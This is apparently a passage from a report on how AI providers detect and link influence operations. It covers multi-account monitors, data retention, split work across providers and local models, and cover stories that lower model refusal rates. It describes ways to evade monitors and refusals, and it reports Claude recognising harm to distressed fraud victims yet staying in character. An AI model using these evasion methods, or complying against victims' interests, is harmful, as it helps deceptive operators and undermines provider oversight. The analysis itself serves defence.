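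A provider with millions of customers might have to divide them into, say, 1,000 groups and monitor each one. If each group had a false alarm in 5% of weeks, or two or three a year, the provider would get about 50 false alarms a week. Dividing the customers would also separate the attacker's accounts from one another. When Khilar put only one attacking account in each group, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

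### Using a few known accounts to find the rest

When the two-scale score raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts on its short list belonged to the attacker, but the list included only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts, or roughly 6 to 15 for an attacker with 50. A provider that links only half of an operator's accounts loses nearly all of the combined evidence, so such a list is useful for starting an investigation but seldom enough to complete it.

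Results were much better when the provider had already identified some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of the total by adding those whose requests were most similar, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. The test used thresholds chosen in hindsight and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, so a real provider should expect to recover fewer. Still, expanding from known accounts is probably the most practical use of embeddings against persona networks. A tip or a shared bank card might expose three accounts, and a search for similar requests could suggest which others to examine.

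Khilar also simulated a test that doesn't rely on similarity. The provider slows down a suspected group at random times and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. The test caught every simulated campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged innocent teams with backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs. Each test took twelve weeks and gave any innocent customers in the group worse service.

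### Innocent accounts that look coordinated

These methods detect coordination, not misuse, and innocent people often coordinate too. Khilar gives two examples: a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. When Khilar had three or ten accounts run a standard maths test on the model, as a customer comparing products might, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

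Innocent users can also send similar requests. After the verdict in a famous trial, thousands of people may want help with a post about it within the same two days. A charity may give its supporters a template for writing to their representatives, and a teacher may ask 30 students each to invent a voter and write as that person. Influence operators also tie their campaigns to the news, so a campaign may well be busiest when innocent users' requests are most alike. Some of the groups a monitor flags will be real political movements, and checking those flags means a company's staff must read activists' conversations.

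There is a mathematical limit here. Suppose that an innocent group whose requests are statistically identical to the campaign's appears in a share π of weeks, independently of other traffic. If the provider allows false alarms in a share α of weeks, then for any possible test:

detection power ≤ α / π

With the false-alarm rate α at 1% and such a group present in one week out of five, no monitor can catch more than 5% of campaigns from the requests alone. If the group is there every week, the limit is 1%. Better embeddings would not help, because the proof applies to any test based on the requests. To catch more, the provider would have to accept more false alarms or find a feature that the innocent group lacks. Real operators often leave one, such as a reused template, so the limit describes the worst case.

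The similarity among innocent accounts also varies over time. In Khilar's earlier weeks, the strongest pattern these accounts shared was 1.14 times as strong as it would be with their requests randomly shuffled, compared with 2.22 times in the later weeks. Khilar considers repeating this measurement on a real provider's logs the most important remaining experiment.

### What carries over to personas

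Nothing in the monitor is specific to distillation, so it should also work on operations with a narrow and unusual subject. Trolling Stone is a good candidate, because few people ask for comments in Argentinian Spanish defending one particular Russian. Reused templates should also make split activity easier to detect. Khilar's monitor caught maths questions placed behind a fixed template in 94% of weeks, and Anthropic linked the more than 3,500 accounts in its largest reported distillation case because they all used the same prompt.

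Personas that comment on politics in general are more like the broad instructions in the table, which the monitor almost never caught. The influence-as-a-service operator's personas differed in politics, language and country, so their embeddings might have little in common, though a human reading the operator's files would have seen the connection immediately. Khilar tested only English and did not test writing style or request timing, either of which might connect personas that discuss different topics.

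Account rotation also makes split activity harder to rejoin. The study excluded accounts with fewer than ten requests in a week. The Bangladeshi operator used each account only briefly, so many of the 29 might have been excluded, and few would have been active in the same week.

Evading detection may also hurt a persona network less than it hurts a distiller. In Khilar's tests, every campaign that escaped all the detectors lost at least 58% of the improvement that a detectable campaign gave the smaller model, because ordinary users rarely ask questions that teach a model maths. But they often ask for the short, casual comments that an influence operator wants. The comparison with personas is an inference, since nobody has run the equivalent experiment on them. Khilar also showed that an attacker who understands such a monitor can weaken it considerably.

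### Monitoring one account or conversation

Two other studies tested what a provider gains from examining several requests together when it already knows they share a source. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied dangerous biology and cybersecurity questions that an attacker had split into harmless-looking parts. It measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An existing safety classifier scored 0.60 on single prompts, and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack.

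Their defence stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from a history of up to 400, and asks a model to judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one, so the benefit depended largely on how well the model could interpret the history. The defence might do worse on personas because it selects prompts that look harmful individually, and a friendly reply or a made-up biography may not look harmful.

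The experiment by Brown and colleagues also assumes that every user has a stable identifier, such as one account. They acknowledge that attackers can rotate accounts, but argue that new accounts cost money, that stricter identity or payment checks could raise the cost, and that the rotation itself may look abnormal. These points are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. Its results apply to account-level monitoring and cannot show how well a provider would do against an operator with 29 accounts.

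In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also published in October, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) studied monitoring within single conversations. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, some of which contained a harmful task split into innocent steps, and tested 17 monitor configurations. A monitor that read only the current message caught 78% of the split tasks while flagging no more than 10% of innocent conversations. One that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%. Context clearly helps when all of it is in one conversation. But a 10% false-positive rate is far too high for detecting something as rare as an influence operation.

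The monitors did worse on the timing of their flags. Depending on the configuration, the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and its completion of the task in only 14% to 50% of cases, mostly because the monitors flagged too early. For one of the main monitoring models, fixing the threshold beforehand lowered this figure by another 12 points on average. In an influence operation, the early steps include writing biographies and sample posts, so a reviewer might well dismiss an early flag as a mistake.

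### Finding the distortion before the accounts

A provider can avoid counting a shared template twice by measuring the effect before looking at who caused it. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, tested this approach in a September study. For each product and period, their system compares the distribution of ratings with the usual one and subtracts the difference expected by chance. Only after fixing that distortion score, *d*, does it look at which accounts took part. An account's score is the sum of *d* over everything it rated:

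S = Σ (number of ratings × d)

An account that repeatedly appears where ratings are distorted builds up a high score, while chance differences tend to cancel out. The researchers inserted fake five-star ratings into historical Amazon reviews and assigned the same fakes to fewer and fewer accounts. The AUC was 0.500, no better than guessing, when each account posted one fake, 0.626 with four per account, and 0.797 with sixteen. Busier accounts were easy to find by counting alone in that test, so the researchers also compared accounts with identical activity, each used eight times, and obtained an AUC of 0.744.

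The study excludes disposable accounts and accounts that nobody can link between uses, so it offers little against rapid rotation. Its method would work better against an operator who keeps the same accounts for months. To apply it to model requests, a provider would need an equivalent of a product's ratings, perhaps the mix of opinions in requests for comments on a particular dispute. A real change in public opinion would also alter that mix. Guo and colleagues accordingly treat the score as a way to rank accounts for investigation, not as proof of coordination.

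### Why linking depends on stored data

All these methods compare requests made at different times, so the provider needs some record of the earlier ones. Khilar's monitor uses the previous four weeks to define normal traffic and at least eight past weeks to set thresholds. Weak evidence takes longer to accumulate. If a week's score is typically twice as likely with a campaign as without one, the best possible test with a 1% false-alarm limit needs on average about:

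ln(100) / ln(2) ≈ 6.6 weeks

If a provider kept the scores and averages but deleted the text, reviewers would have nothing to read and output matching would be impossible. Storing embeddings instead would not remove the privacy problem, because an embedding still reveals roughly what a message was about.

By default, OpenAI keeps API abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. In June 2026 Anthropic imposed 30-day retention on its most capable models, even for many organisations whose contracts had previously meant it stored nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that the company has not argued that 30 days is the right period. Thirty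 days is short for an influence operation. If an operator replaced its account every two weeks, the provider would hold text from only two or three accounts at a time, unless it had flagged and kept older material.

When a provider stores prompts, everyone who sent them loses some privacy. Anthropic limits this loss by barring staff from reading conversations by default, letting only a few approved reviewers see flagged ones, and recording every access in a log that they cannot alter. Even so, many banks and other regulated firms could not accept the policy, because they would have needed to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance, and Khilar warns that pooling all users' requests can create new ways for private information to leak. These objections are stronger for group monitoring than for a check on one suspect,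 because group monitoring works only if the provider analyses innocent accounts too.

### The gap left by zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, a provider does not store the customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing safety systems for such customers evaluate each interaction individually. This is request-level detection, so an operator with such a contract could send hundreds of requests from one account, without splitting the activity, and no evidence would accumulate from one request to the next. OpenAI has to approve these contracts, so someone with a temporary email address is unlikely to get one, but a marketing firm that runs personas for its clients might.

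Both companies are trying to close the gap without reading the data themselves. OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, analyses related interactions automatically. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a problem, and can take action against the customer on that basis.

Anthropic released a public beta of its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in November 2026. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days but can store them in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software occasionally scans them for 15 minutes. The customer receives an alert with details of the relevant conversations. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the conversations.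 Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that the system's case files contain neither prompts nor responses.

This arrangement makes sense when an outsider has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It is much less useful when the customer is the operator, because only the operator could read the evidence. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists threats including cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, but not influence operations. Because each customer stores its own data, the system is presumably better at connecting one customer's sessions than accounts registered to different customers. Anthropic's 30-day rule also covers only its most capable models, which an operator does not need for writing comments. No retention rule gives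 a provider access to requests the operator sent to another company.

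## Dividing the work among several AI providers and local models

A provider can search its own records for accounts that resemble each other, but it can't search a competitor's. An operator who uses several companies' models therefore splits the evidence so that no single company can piece it together. Each company may see only one kind of work, which often looks harmless without the rest. If the operator runs a model on their own computers, no provider sees those requests at all.

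Operators also have reasons other than evasion to use several models, since one may write well and another may make video. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it was increasingly banning people who appeared to use more than one model. The published cases seldom establish why operators use several.

### Prompts meant for another company's tools

Stop News, the Russian operation that returned after OpenAI exposed it, used ChatGPT for one stage of making short videos. In the most elaborate cases OpenAI found, the operators generated a script in Russian, broke it into two-sentence snippets and asked ChatGPT to write a video prompt for each. They then had it translate the whole script into French. Another company's tool apparently produced the video, but OpenAI could not confirm which one. One video, posted on TikTok, praised Russia's Africa Corps, a military force.

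The company that made the video may have received only scene descriptions. Without the script, a few seconds of soldiers in a village could belong to a documentary. OpenAI had the script, which contained the political message, but it had to find the finished video on TikTok and compare the pictures with the prompts. One caption contained a French grammatical error that was absent from ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI took this as a sign that somebody had transcribed the caption from the audio. Converting text to speech and back before publication makes it harder to match the published text to the model's output.

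The extra work brought the operation only a modest audience. Its YouTube and TikTok channels with an AI-generated newsreader had about 1,900 followers each, and the most viewed video reached 63,300 views. OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation from Category 3 to Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, partly because VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, had shown that the operation's claimed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

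A second Russian case, which OpenAI named No Bell, involved Google's model Gemini. The name refers to an article arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The user generated articles and Facebook posts about African politics with ChatGPT, and sometimes asked it to write image prompts for Gemini. Once, the user asked ChatGPT to modify an image that Gemini had apparently made, then used the result as the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya.

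OpenAI started investigating after a lead from Meta, which banned the operation's Facebook pages. Many of the articles appeared under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a PhD holder from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library. His photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile. Neither ChatGPT's records nor Gemini's would have exposed the false doctorate, because the evidence against it was in Norwegian catalogues and on a Russian networking site.

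### Evasion or the best tool for the job

OpenAI wrote that the No Bell user appeared to have experimented with different models, which could reflect curiosity as easily as caution. The motive is clearer in the Bangladeshi operation with 29 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the operator probably took the image prompts to other companies because Claude doesn't generate images. The split did not hide the operation's purpose from Anthropic, because the batches that contained the image prompts also contained the fabricated news.

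It is harder to guess why the Stop News operators used another tool for video, since OpenAI has its own video model, Sora, and a user in the operation linked to Rybar made promotional clips with it. The Stop News operators may have preferred the other tool's results or price, or may have wanted to let OpenAI see less of their work. Exposure does seem to have affected their use of AI-generated images, which VIGINUM observed fell drastically after Meta and OpenAI published reports on the operation.

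Deliberate switching between models is better documented outside influence operations. In its chapter on biology, Anthropic lists "multi-model fallback" among the ways users evade its controls. The term presumably means trying another model when one refuses.

A provider loses the same evidence whatever an operator's motive for splitting the work, but the motive affects what the operator will do next. An operator who went elsewhere for video may return when the first provider offers better video, whereas one who is hiding will stay away. The motive also affects what a provider can infer from the split. Designers, advertisers and film-makers routinely write a prompt with one model and use it in another, so a request for a Gemini prompt is hardly evidence of abuse.

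### A refused plan that went ahead

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile comments, emails to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations that she had far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The memes posted with it do not appear to have come from OpenAI's models.

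The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the campaign, but the campaign went ahead without it. OpenAI learned this only because the user later came back for help with a status report. If the user had written the report elsewhere, OpenAI would have seen only the refused request.

The user called the wider programme "cyber special operations". One draft report claimed that 300 people worked on it in a single province, and others described locally run AI models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Both are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker seeing the requests. OpenAI could not confirm the claim. The user wrote only that teams had experimented with these models, so it is unclear whether they produced the material about Takaichi. Officials reporting to their superiors also have reason to make their methods sound advanced.

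The user was more candid about results, reporting that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Another update recorded more than 50,000 posts across over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. Operators who run a local model can generate as much text as they want, but they still have to find an audience and keep their accounts online.

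### Three models behind a dating service

The most complete description of work divided among providers is of a dating-app fraud. A Chinese app studio, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages, about 500 each, to at least 25,000 people. The apps charged users for continued messaging and matching.

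The studio gave different models separate jobs:

- Claude wrote the personas' side of the conversations.
- A small model from another company suggested replies to human gig workers, rated the attractiveness of faces and moderated photos and voice recordings.
- An image-editing model made the profile pictures.

The gig workers, about one for every three AI personas, did what software could not, such as making live video calls and following customers on social media. A suspicious customer who asked for a video call could therefore get one with a real person.

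The work looked fairly ordinary from within any one of these companies. The instructions to Claude read like those of a role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible within any exchange. The instructions forbade the personas to admit that they were automated, but a legitimate companion app might do the same to preserve a fiction that its customers understand. This was a fraud because the customers believed they were paying to talk to people, and the evidence for that was in the apps' advertising and payment systems. In a few sampled exchanges, some with customers who described serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still answered in character.

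The studio had also spread its use of Claude across many throwaway organisations and Chinese proxy services. Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often catch such accounts, so the way the studio obtained access was more revealing than most of its requests.

A persona network could use the same arrangement, with one model for conversation, another for profile pictures and a few employees for phone calls. No published influence case matches it fully. Political personas would eventually have to express political opinions, which would give the conversation model's provider more evidence for detecting them than flirtation does. The company that made their portraits would see no more than it did in this case.

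### Operations that run their own models

The best evidence of an influence operation running its own model concerns CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted at least 300 websites the network set up that year, most of them posing as local news outlets. The security company concluded that CopyCop very likely rewrites other outlets' articles on servers it controls, using an "uncensored" version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, modified to refuse fewer requests.

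Much of the evidence comes from John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites. He said publicly that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain Western models, and a television interview showed a program of his running a model locally. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have also reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for his servers. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that Western bias kept existing models from being very good at amplifying Russian news. By his account, he wanted a model better suited to that purpose, but using his own model also let him escape a provider's attention.

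Running the model had a drawback, because some published articles included its comments on the task. One CopyCop article from February 2025 contained a description of how the text would be rewritten and a note that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. Other articles included comments that the source text was unclear. Recorded Future thinks the operators struggle to get clean articles because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. That is plausible for a small model from 2024, but newer open-weight models may not have the problem. Careless publishing also matters, since an operator who read the articles would have noticed the comments.

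Such leaks allowed researchers to watch another operation change models. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 X accounts with conservative personas that tried to influence American elections. Many of its more than 130,000 posts were replies about sport, probably meant as camouflage. In May 2024 one account replied to a senator with a stock message introducing an AI model trained by OpenAI. In June the network switched to Dolphin, a modified model with fewer restrictions, and its posts began to include notes about the instructions they followed. After that, OpenAI had no new requests to examine. Linvill and Warren could not tell who ran the network, but thought a domestic campaign was possible, if not likely. The leaks also do not show whether the operator ran Dolphin on its own computers or rented access to it.

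The same doubt applies to GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appears to have built influence operations aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that internal documents leaked to Vanderbilt University describe synthetic personas that GoLaxy made with tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model. Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security has since published the documents as *The GoLaxy Documents*. In an opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Vanderbilt researchers wrote that GoLaxy's public AI platform works with DeepSeek-R1 and the supercomputers of Sugon, which invested in GoLaxy. GoLaxy therefore seems to have had access to plenty of hardware, but it did not necessarily run the persona work on it.

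DeepSeek also sells access to its models as an online service, and customers of such a service still have a provider, which may not be the one they chose. Anthropic discovered that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. The DeepSeek customers whose requests reached Anthropic this way included engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. None of the published examples is an influence operation, but an operator who chose one of these services to avoid American monitoring could have been monitored anyway.

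### How well small models keep a persona

CopyCop mostly rewrites news, which is easier than keeping hundreds of invented people consistent. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested the harder task with four models that can run on ordinary consumer hardware. He wrote eight personas, from far left to far right, and had each model reply as each persona to 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum. The models answered the original post in half the tests and a persuasive reply to it in the other half, producing 11,520 replies in total. Another locally run model scored each one from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance, and these three scores were averaged to measure persona fidelity.

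The persona's description affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When a persona had to answer a counter-argument, its replies followed the assigned ideology more closely and were more often extreme. Olejnik concluded that small groups could fully automate the production of influence content without using a provider at any stage.

The scoring is weak because the judge was a version of one of the four models under test, and no human read the replies to see whether they were convincing. Still, if the description matters more than the model, an operator can move a persona to another provider or a local model without changing its voice much. The persona would also keep recognisable habits after the switch, and Olejnik suggests looking for accounts that are unnaturally consistent across different discussions. That idea needs testing on real people, since a committed activist can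 also sound the same in every thread.

When an operator runs everything locally, there are no prompts to read, no accounts to link and no stored answers to match with public posts, so investigators have to work from the operation's public side. Recorded Future found new CopyCop sites through shared servers and domain names registered in batches, and it traced 43 throwaway email addresses that the operators had used to register French sites. Using local models doesn't hide websites and social media accounts, because the audience still has to be able to reach them.

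### Why operators still use monitored models

Olejnik argued in 2025 that a covert operation can't safely rely on someone else's servers, and wrote that no confirmed state actor had yet run a significant operation that way. Several state-linked operators have since relied on such servers. Anthropic linked one operation on Claude to United Arab Emirates officials with high confidence, and traced three Iranian accounts to named state propaganda institutions.

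In June 2026, OpenAI banned two China-linked clusters that had used American AI to generate complaints about American AI and technology policy. OpenAI found this ironic, given that the "cyber special operations" reports emphasised local Chinese models, but said it could not determine why the operators had used American AI.

Operators likely keep using hosted models partly because many want a capable assistant for the whole job, including the parts the public never sees. The operators of a Turkish company's election platform aimed at Malaysia used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts and score its staff's articles. The Chinese police user wanted reports polished. A small local model may be good enough for angry comments but poor at these jobs,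 though the gap narrows as open-weight models improve.

Convenience probably matters as well. A local model needs hardware and somebody to maintain it, while an online account works immediately, and a banned user may lose little more than the time it takes to open another. Contractors may use the same tools they use for other clients. These explanations are inferences, and no operator has confirmed them publicly.

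The number of published cases doesn't indicate which choice is more common, because an operator who does everything locally won't appear in providers' reports. The police user appeared in OpenAI's report because they used ChatGPT for part of the work, the paperwork.

### What companies tell each other

Companies can recover some of the divided evidence by sharing it. A simple calculation shows both the benefit and the difficulty. Suppose, as before, that the odds that a customer is an operator start at 1 to 10,000, and that three providers each hold independent evidence that multiplies those odds by 25. Each provider alone would put the odds at 1 to 400. Together they would reach:

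25³ / 10,000 ≈ 1.6 to 1

That is a probability of about 61%, enough to justify an investigation. But the providers first have to know that they share a customer, and when each one's own evidence gives odds of only 1 to 400, none of them has much reason to mention the customer to the others. Providers tend to start sharing information when one company or an outside group already has strong evidence.

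A good tip saves the provider that receives it a lot of work. If half of a source's tips are right, the provider starts with even odds that a new one is right, before reading any requests. A lead from Meta started the No Bell investigation, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator. Researchers at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip in the Central African case. Most of the content looked like the work of a local radio journalist, but the researchers had reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station. They also helped confirm who was involved.

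Public reports can also help providers link an actor's activity across companies, without a private tip. After Anthropic described the influence-as-a-service operation in 2025, OpenAI recognised the actor as the one behind A2Z, an operation it had disrupted the year before. Neither company's records alone would have shown that the same actor had used both companies' models.

The companies usually call what they share "indicators", and some last longer than others.

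| Information | What a recipient can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses and social media handles | Search for the same person among its own users | The operator can register new ones |
| Domains and servers | Find requests that mention the sites, or block links to them | Some servers also host innocent customers |
| Published posts and hashtags | Compare them with text its own model produced | The provider must have kept the text |
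| Descriptions of behaviour, such as a fixed output format | Recognise the operation after it changes accounts | Innocent customers may work the same way |

An exact match on an identifier can be very strong evidence. OpenAI found that the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic published a sample of the domains from the French agency's network of 70 fake news sites, and a technical identifier that tied the whole network to one account.

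Different recipients need different details. In the dating-app case, Anthropic told the other AI companies how the studio had used their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their reviews. It published only the infrastructure it believed the studio controlled. This was sensible, because blocking a reseller's server could cut off many people who had nothing to do with the fraud.

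### The limits of sharing

Providers can share a description of behaviour without naming anyone, but email addresses and conversations are personal data. European data-protection law, for example, requires a company to have a legal basis for sharing them, and a suspicion at odds of 1 to 400 is a weak basis. Contracts with business customers may restrict sharing further, and a provider that doesn't store prompts can't share them. Domains and public posts raise fewer of these problems, which may be one reason published indicators include so many of them.

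Competition law is another likely constraint. AI companies are rivals, so an agreement to ban any customer that one of them bans could look like a collective refusal to deal. Sharing evidence and letting each company decide for itself is easier to defend. The companies' threat reports describe their private sharing mostly in general terms, so outsiders can't judge how much these constraints reduce it.

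Companies also have commercial reasons to share little with each other. A detailed tip can reveal how a provider detects misuse, what it failed to catch and who its customers are. Some companies also distrust each other. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, so they seem unlikely to exchange confidential information with Anthropic about Chinese influence operations. An operator who divides work between an American provider and a Chinese one is probably less likely to be caught through information sharing than one who uses two American providers.

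Publishing findings avoids some of these obstacles, but operators can read them too. Stop News used fewer AI-generated images after reports on it came out, which suggests that its operators read those reports. A company that publishes an operation's fixed output format may help its competitors for a month before the operators change it.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If every provider acted on a wrong accusation, an innocent customer would lose access to all of them, and the number of bans would look like confirmation even though they all rested on the same accusation. A provider that receives a tip therefore has to investigate for itself, as Anthropic did after both of its tips. It has to read the customer's requests and decide whether their stated purpose is true.

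## Fiction, marketing and research as cover stories

A false purpose can mislead both the model, which may help or refuse, and a classifier, a second program that the provider runs alongside the model. The classifier checks the request, the answer or both and may flag them. Some classifiers block the answer immediately, while others only alert a reviewer.

A cover story changes the apparent purpose of a request but leaves the requested text much the same. An operator who wants 20 complaints about a dam from invented farmers could ask for them as dialogue for a novel, sample copy for an environmental charity or test data for software that detects fake comments. The operator could post the resulting complaints in all three cases.

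The operator learns at once whether the cover story worked, because the model either writes the complaints or refuses. A classifier that only alerts a reviewer gives no such feedback. An operator might therefore reword a request until the model helps, without knowing that the classifier flagged every attempt.

Anyone can invent a purpose for a request, so the value of a stated purpose as evidence depends on how often operators and innocent customers each state it. Suppose 20% of innocent persona requests mention a novel but only 2% of operators' requests do. Mentioning a novel then divides the odds that the customer is an operator by ten. If operators notice this and start mentioning novels in 20% of their requests too, a mention no longer changes the odds, and at 40% it doubles them. A cover story therefore helps an operator only while the provider overestimates how strongly it indicates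 innocence.

### How a stated purpose changes refusals

The most detailed recent experiment concerns dishonest arguments, which are a common ingredient of propaganda, and did not involve personas. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four models to deflect 80 claims by changing the subject, attacking the speaker or pointing to somebody else's wrongdoing. Kanke varied how the request was presented, including its stated purpose, and had two other models judge nearly 24,000 answers. The models refused at very different rates:

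| Stated purpose | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Political campaigning | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Manipulating an opponent | 66% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Teaching students to recognise manipulation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stating an educational purpose almost eliminated refusals. Citing political campaigning made Claude and GPT-5.5 refuse more often, and Claude refused those requests more often than ones that openly admitted manipulation, so a badly chosen cover story can be worse than none. Refusals varied little between the 80 claims, with average rates ranging from 19% to 30%. DeepSeek and Grok would have helped an operator who gave no cover story.

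When the stated purpose was educational, 89% to 99% of each model's answers named the manipulative technique beside the example. These labels are weak protection because an operator can delete them. A classifier could look for them, but it would also flag many legitimate users, such as debate teachers. The prompt versions differed in format and in the role they gave the model as well as in purpose, so the results can't isolate the effect of purpose. No human checked the judges' scores.

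Cover stories helped less in other experiments. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. It used four framings, from a plain request to one that cast the model as an influencer or campaigner. The models complied most often with the plain request, perhaps because an elaborate role gives them more reasons to refuse. Compliance ranged from 9% to 91% across models.

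*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) tested a change of purpose more directly. The researchers edited 13 requests so that the goal became improving a document instead of misleading its readers, and sent both versions to eight models. Refusals fell only from 44.2% to 41%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few requests. Asking whether an action was acceptable, instead of asking for help with it, raised refusals from 52% to 88%. The models could apparently recognise many problems that they overlooked when asked for help. This is a good argument for a separate classifier whose only task is to judge requests.

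Disguised requests can also work on newer models. *SciIntBench* (2026), which also covers research misconduct, found that newer models usually refused more often than older ones, but that disguised requests still succeeded more often than open ones.

### Fiction and roleplay

Novelists, game designers and companion apps all need invented characters. Roleplay is an unusually convenient cover story for a persona network because it produces the very personas the operator needs. An operator who asks a model to answer as a retired teacher who hates the government need only omit that readers will think the teacher is real. The dating-app studio made the same omission about its customers.

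Models seem vulnerable to these cover stories. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic reported that failures in several areas of harm were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or roleplay. The finding came from experts reading transcripts, and Anthropic gave no failure rate for it.

*PersonaHate* (2026) reports refusal rates for older models. Its researchers, who wanted examples of hate speech for research on the subject, sent each model 3,400 direct requests and 3,400 requests to write as one of 100 personas. The persona prompts reduced refusals much more for GPT-4o-mini (from 96.2% to 29.5%) than for Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 100% to 79.9%) or Claude 3 Haiku (from 100% to 87.7%). The researchers counted refusals by searching for common phrases, so they may have missed some that were worded differently.

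Roleplay appeared in a real operation, GTG-14010, a Chinese effort to monitor and recruit Uyghurs in Syria. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator, who worked in Chinese, had Claude play an Arabic-speaking "expert" and check deceptive messages for dialect, military terminology and fit with the targets' psychology. It's unclear whether this role was a cover story, since people often give a model a role to get better advice.

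Claude declined several of the operator's other requests, including some for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. Anthropic has not published the wording of these requests, so the reason for the refusals is uncertain. Scale is a plausible reason, because asking a model for a crowd of fake people is more unusual than asking it to act as a consultant. The refusals did not end the operation, which also planned to use bots and coordinated complaints against Uyghur journalists abroad. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts.

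### Marketing

Advertising agencies write in other people's voices for a living, so a marketing purpose explains most of the signals that a bulk request contains.

*How we tricked AI chatbots into creating misinformation* (UTS, 2025) describes a simple test of this cover story. Tian and Rizoiu, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, asked a commercial model for disinformation about Australian political parties, and it refused. When they presented the request as a marketing simulation, the model produced a campaign with hashtags, posts for different platforms and ideas for images. The campaign falsely described the Labor Party's retirement-savings policy as a kind of inheritance tax. The test was a demonstration without success rates, and the result may not hold for current models. Kanke's findings suggest that some models have become wary of requests that mention political campaigning,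 although honest campaigns make such requests too.

The Kenyan operator, GTG-54004, who used one template for politics and retail brands, barely had to invent a cover story, because the operator already had a marketing persona, "SHANKI" or "Elkins Marketer". For the political work, the operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 posts. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. In some sessions, Claude packaged the posts in a small interactive tool with a button for copying them all.

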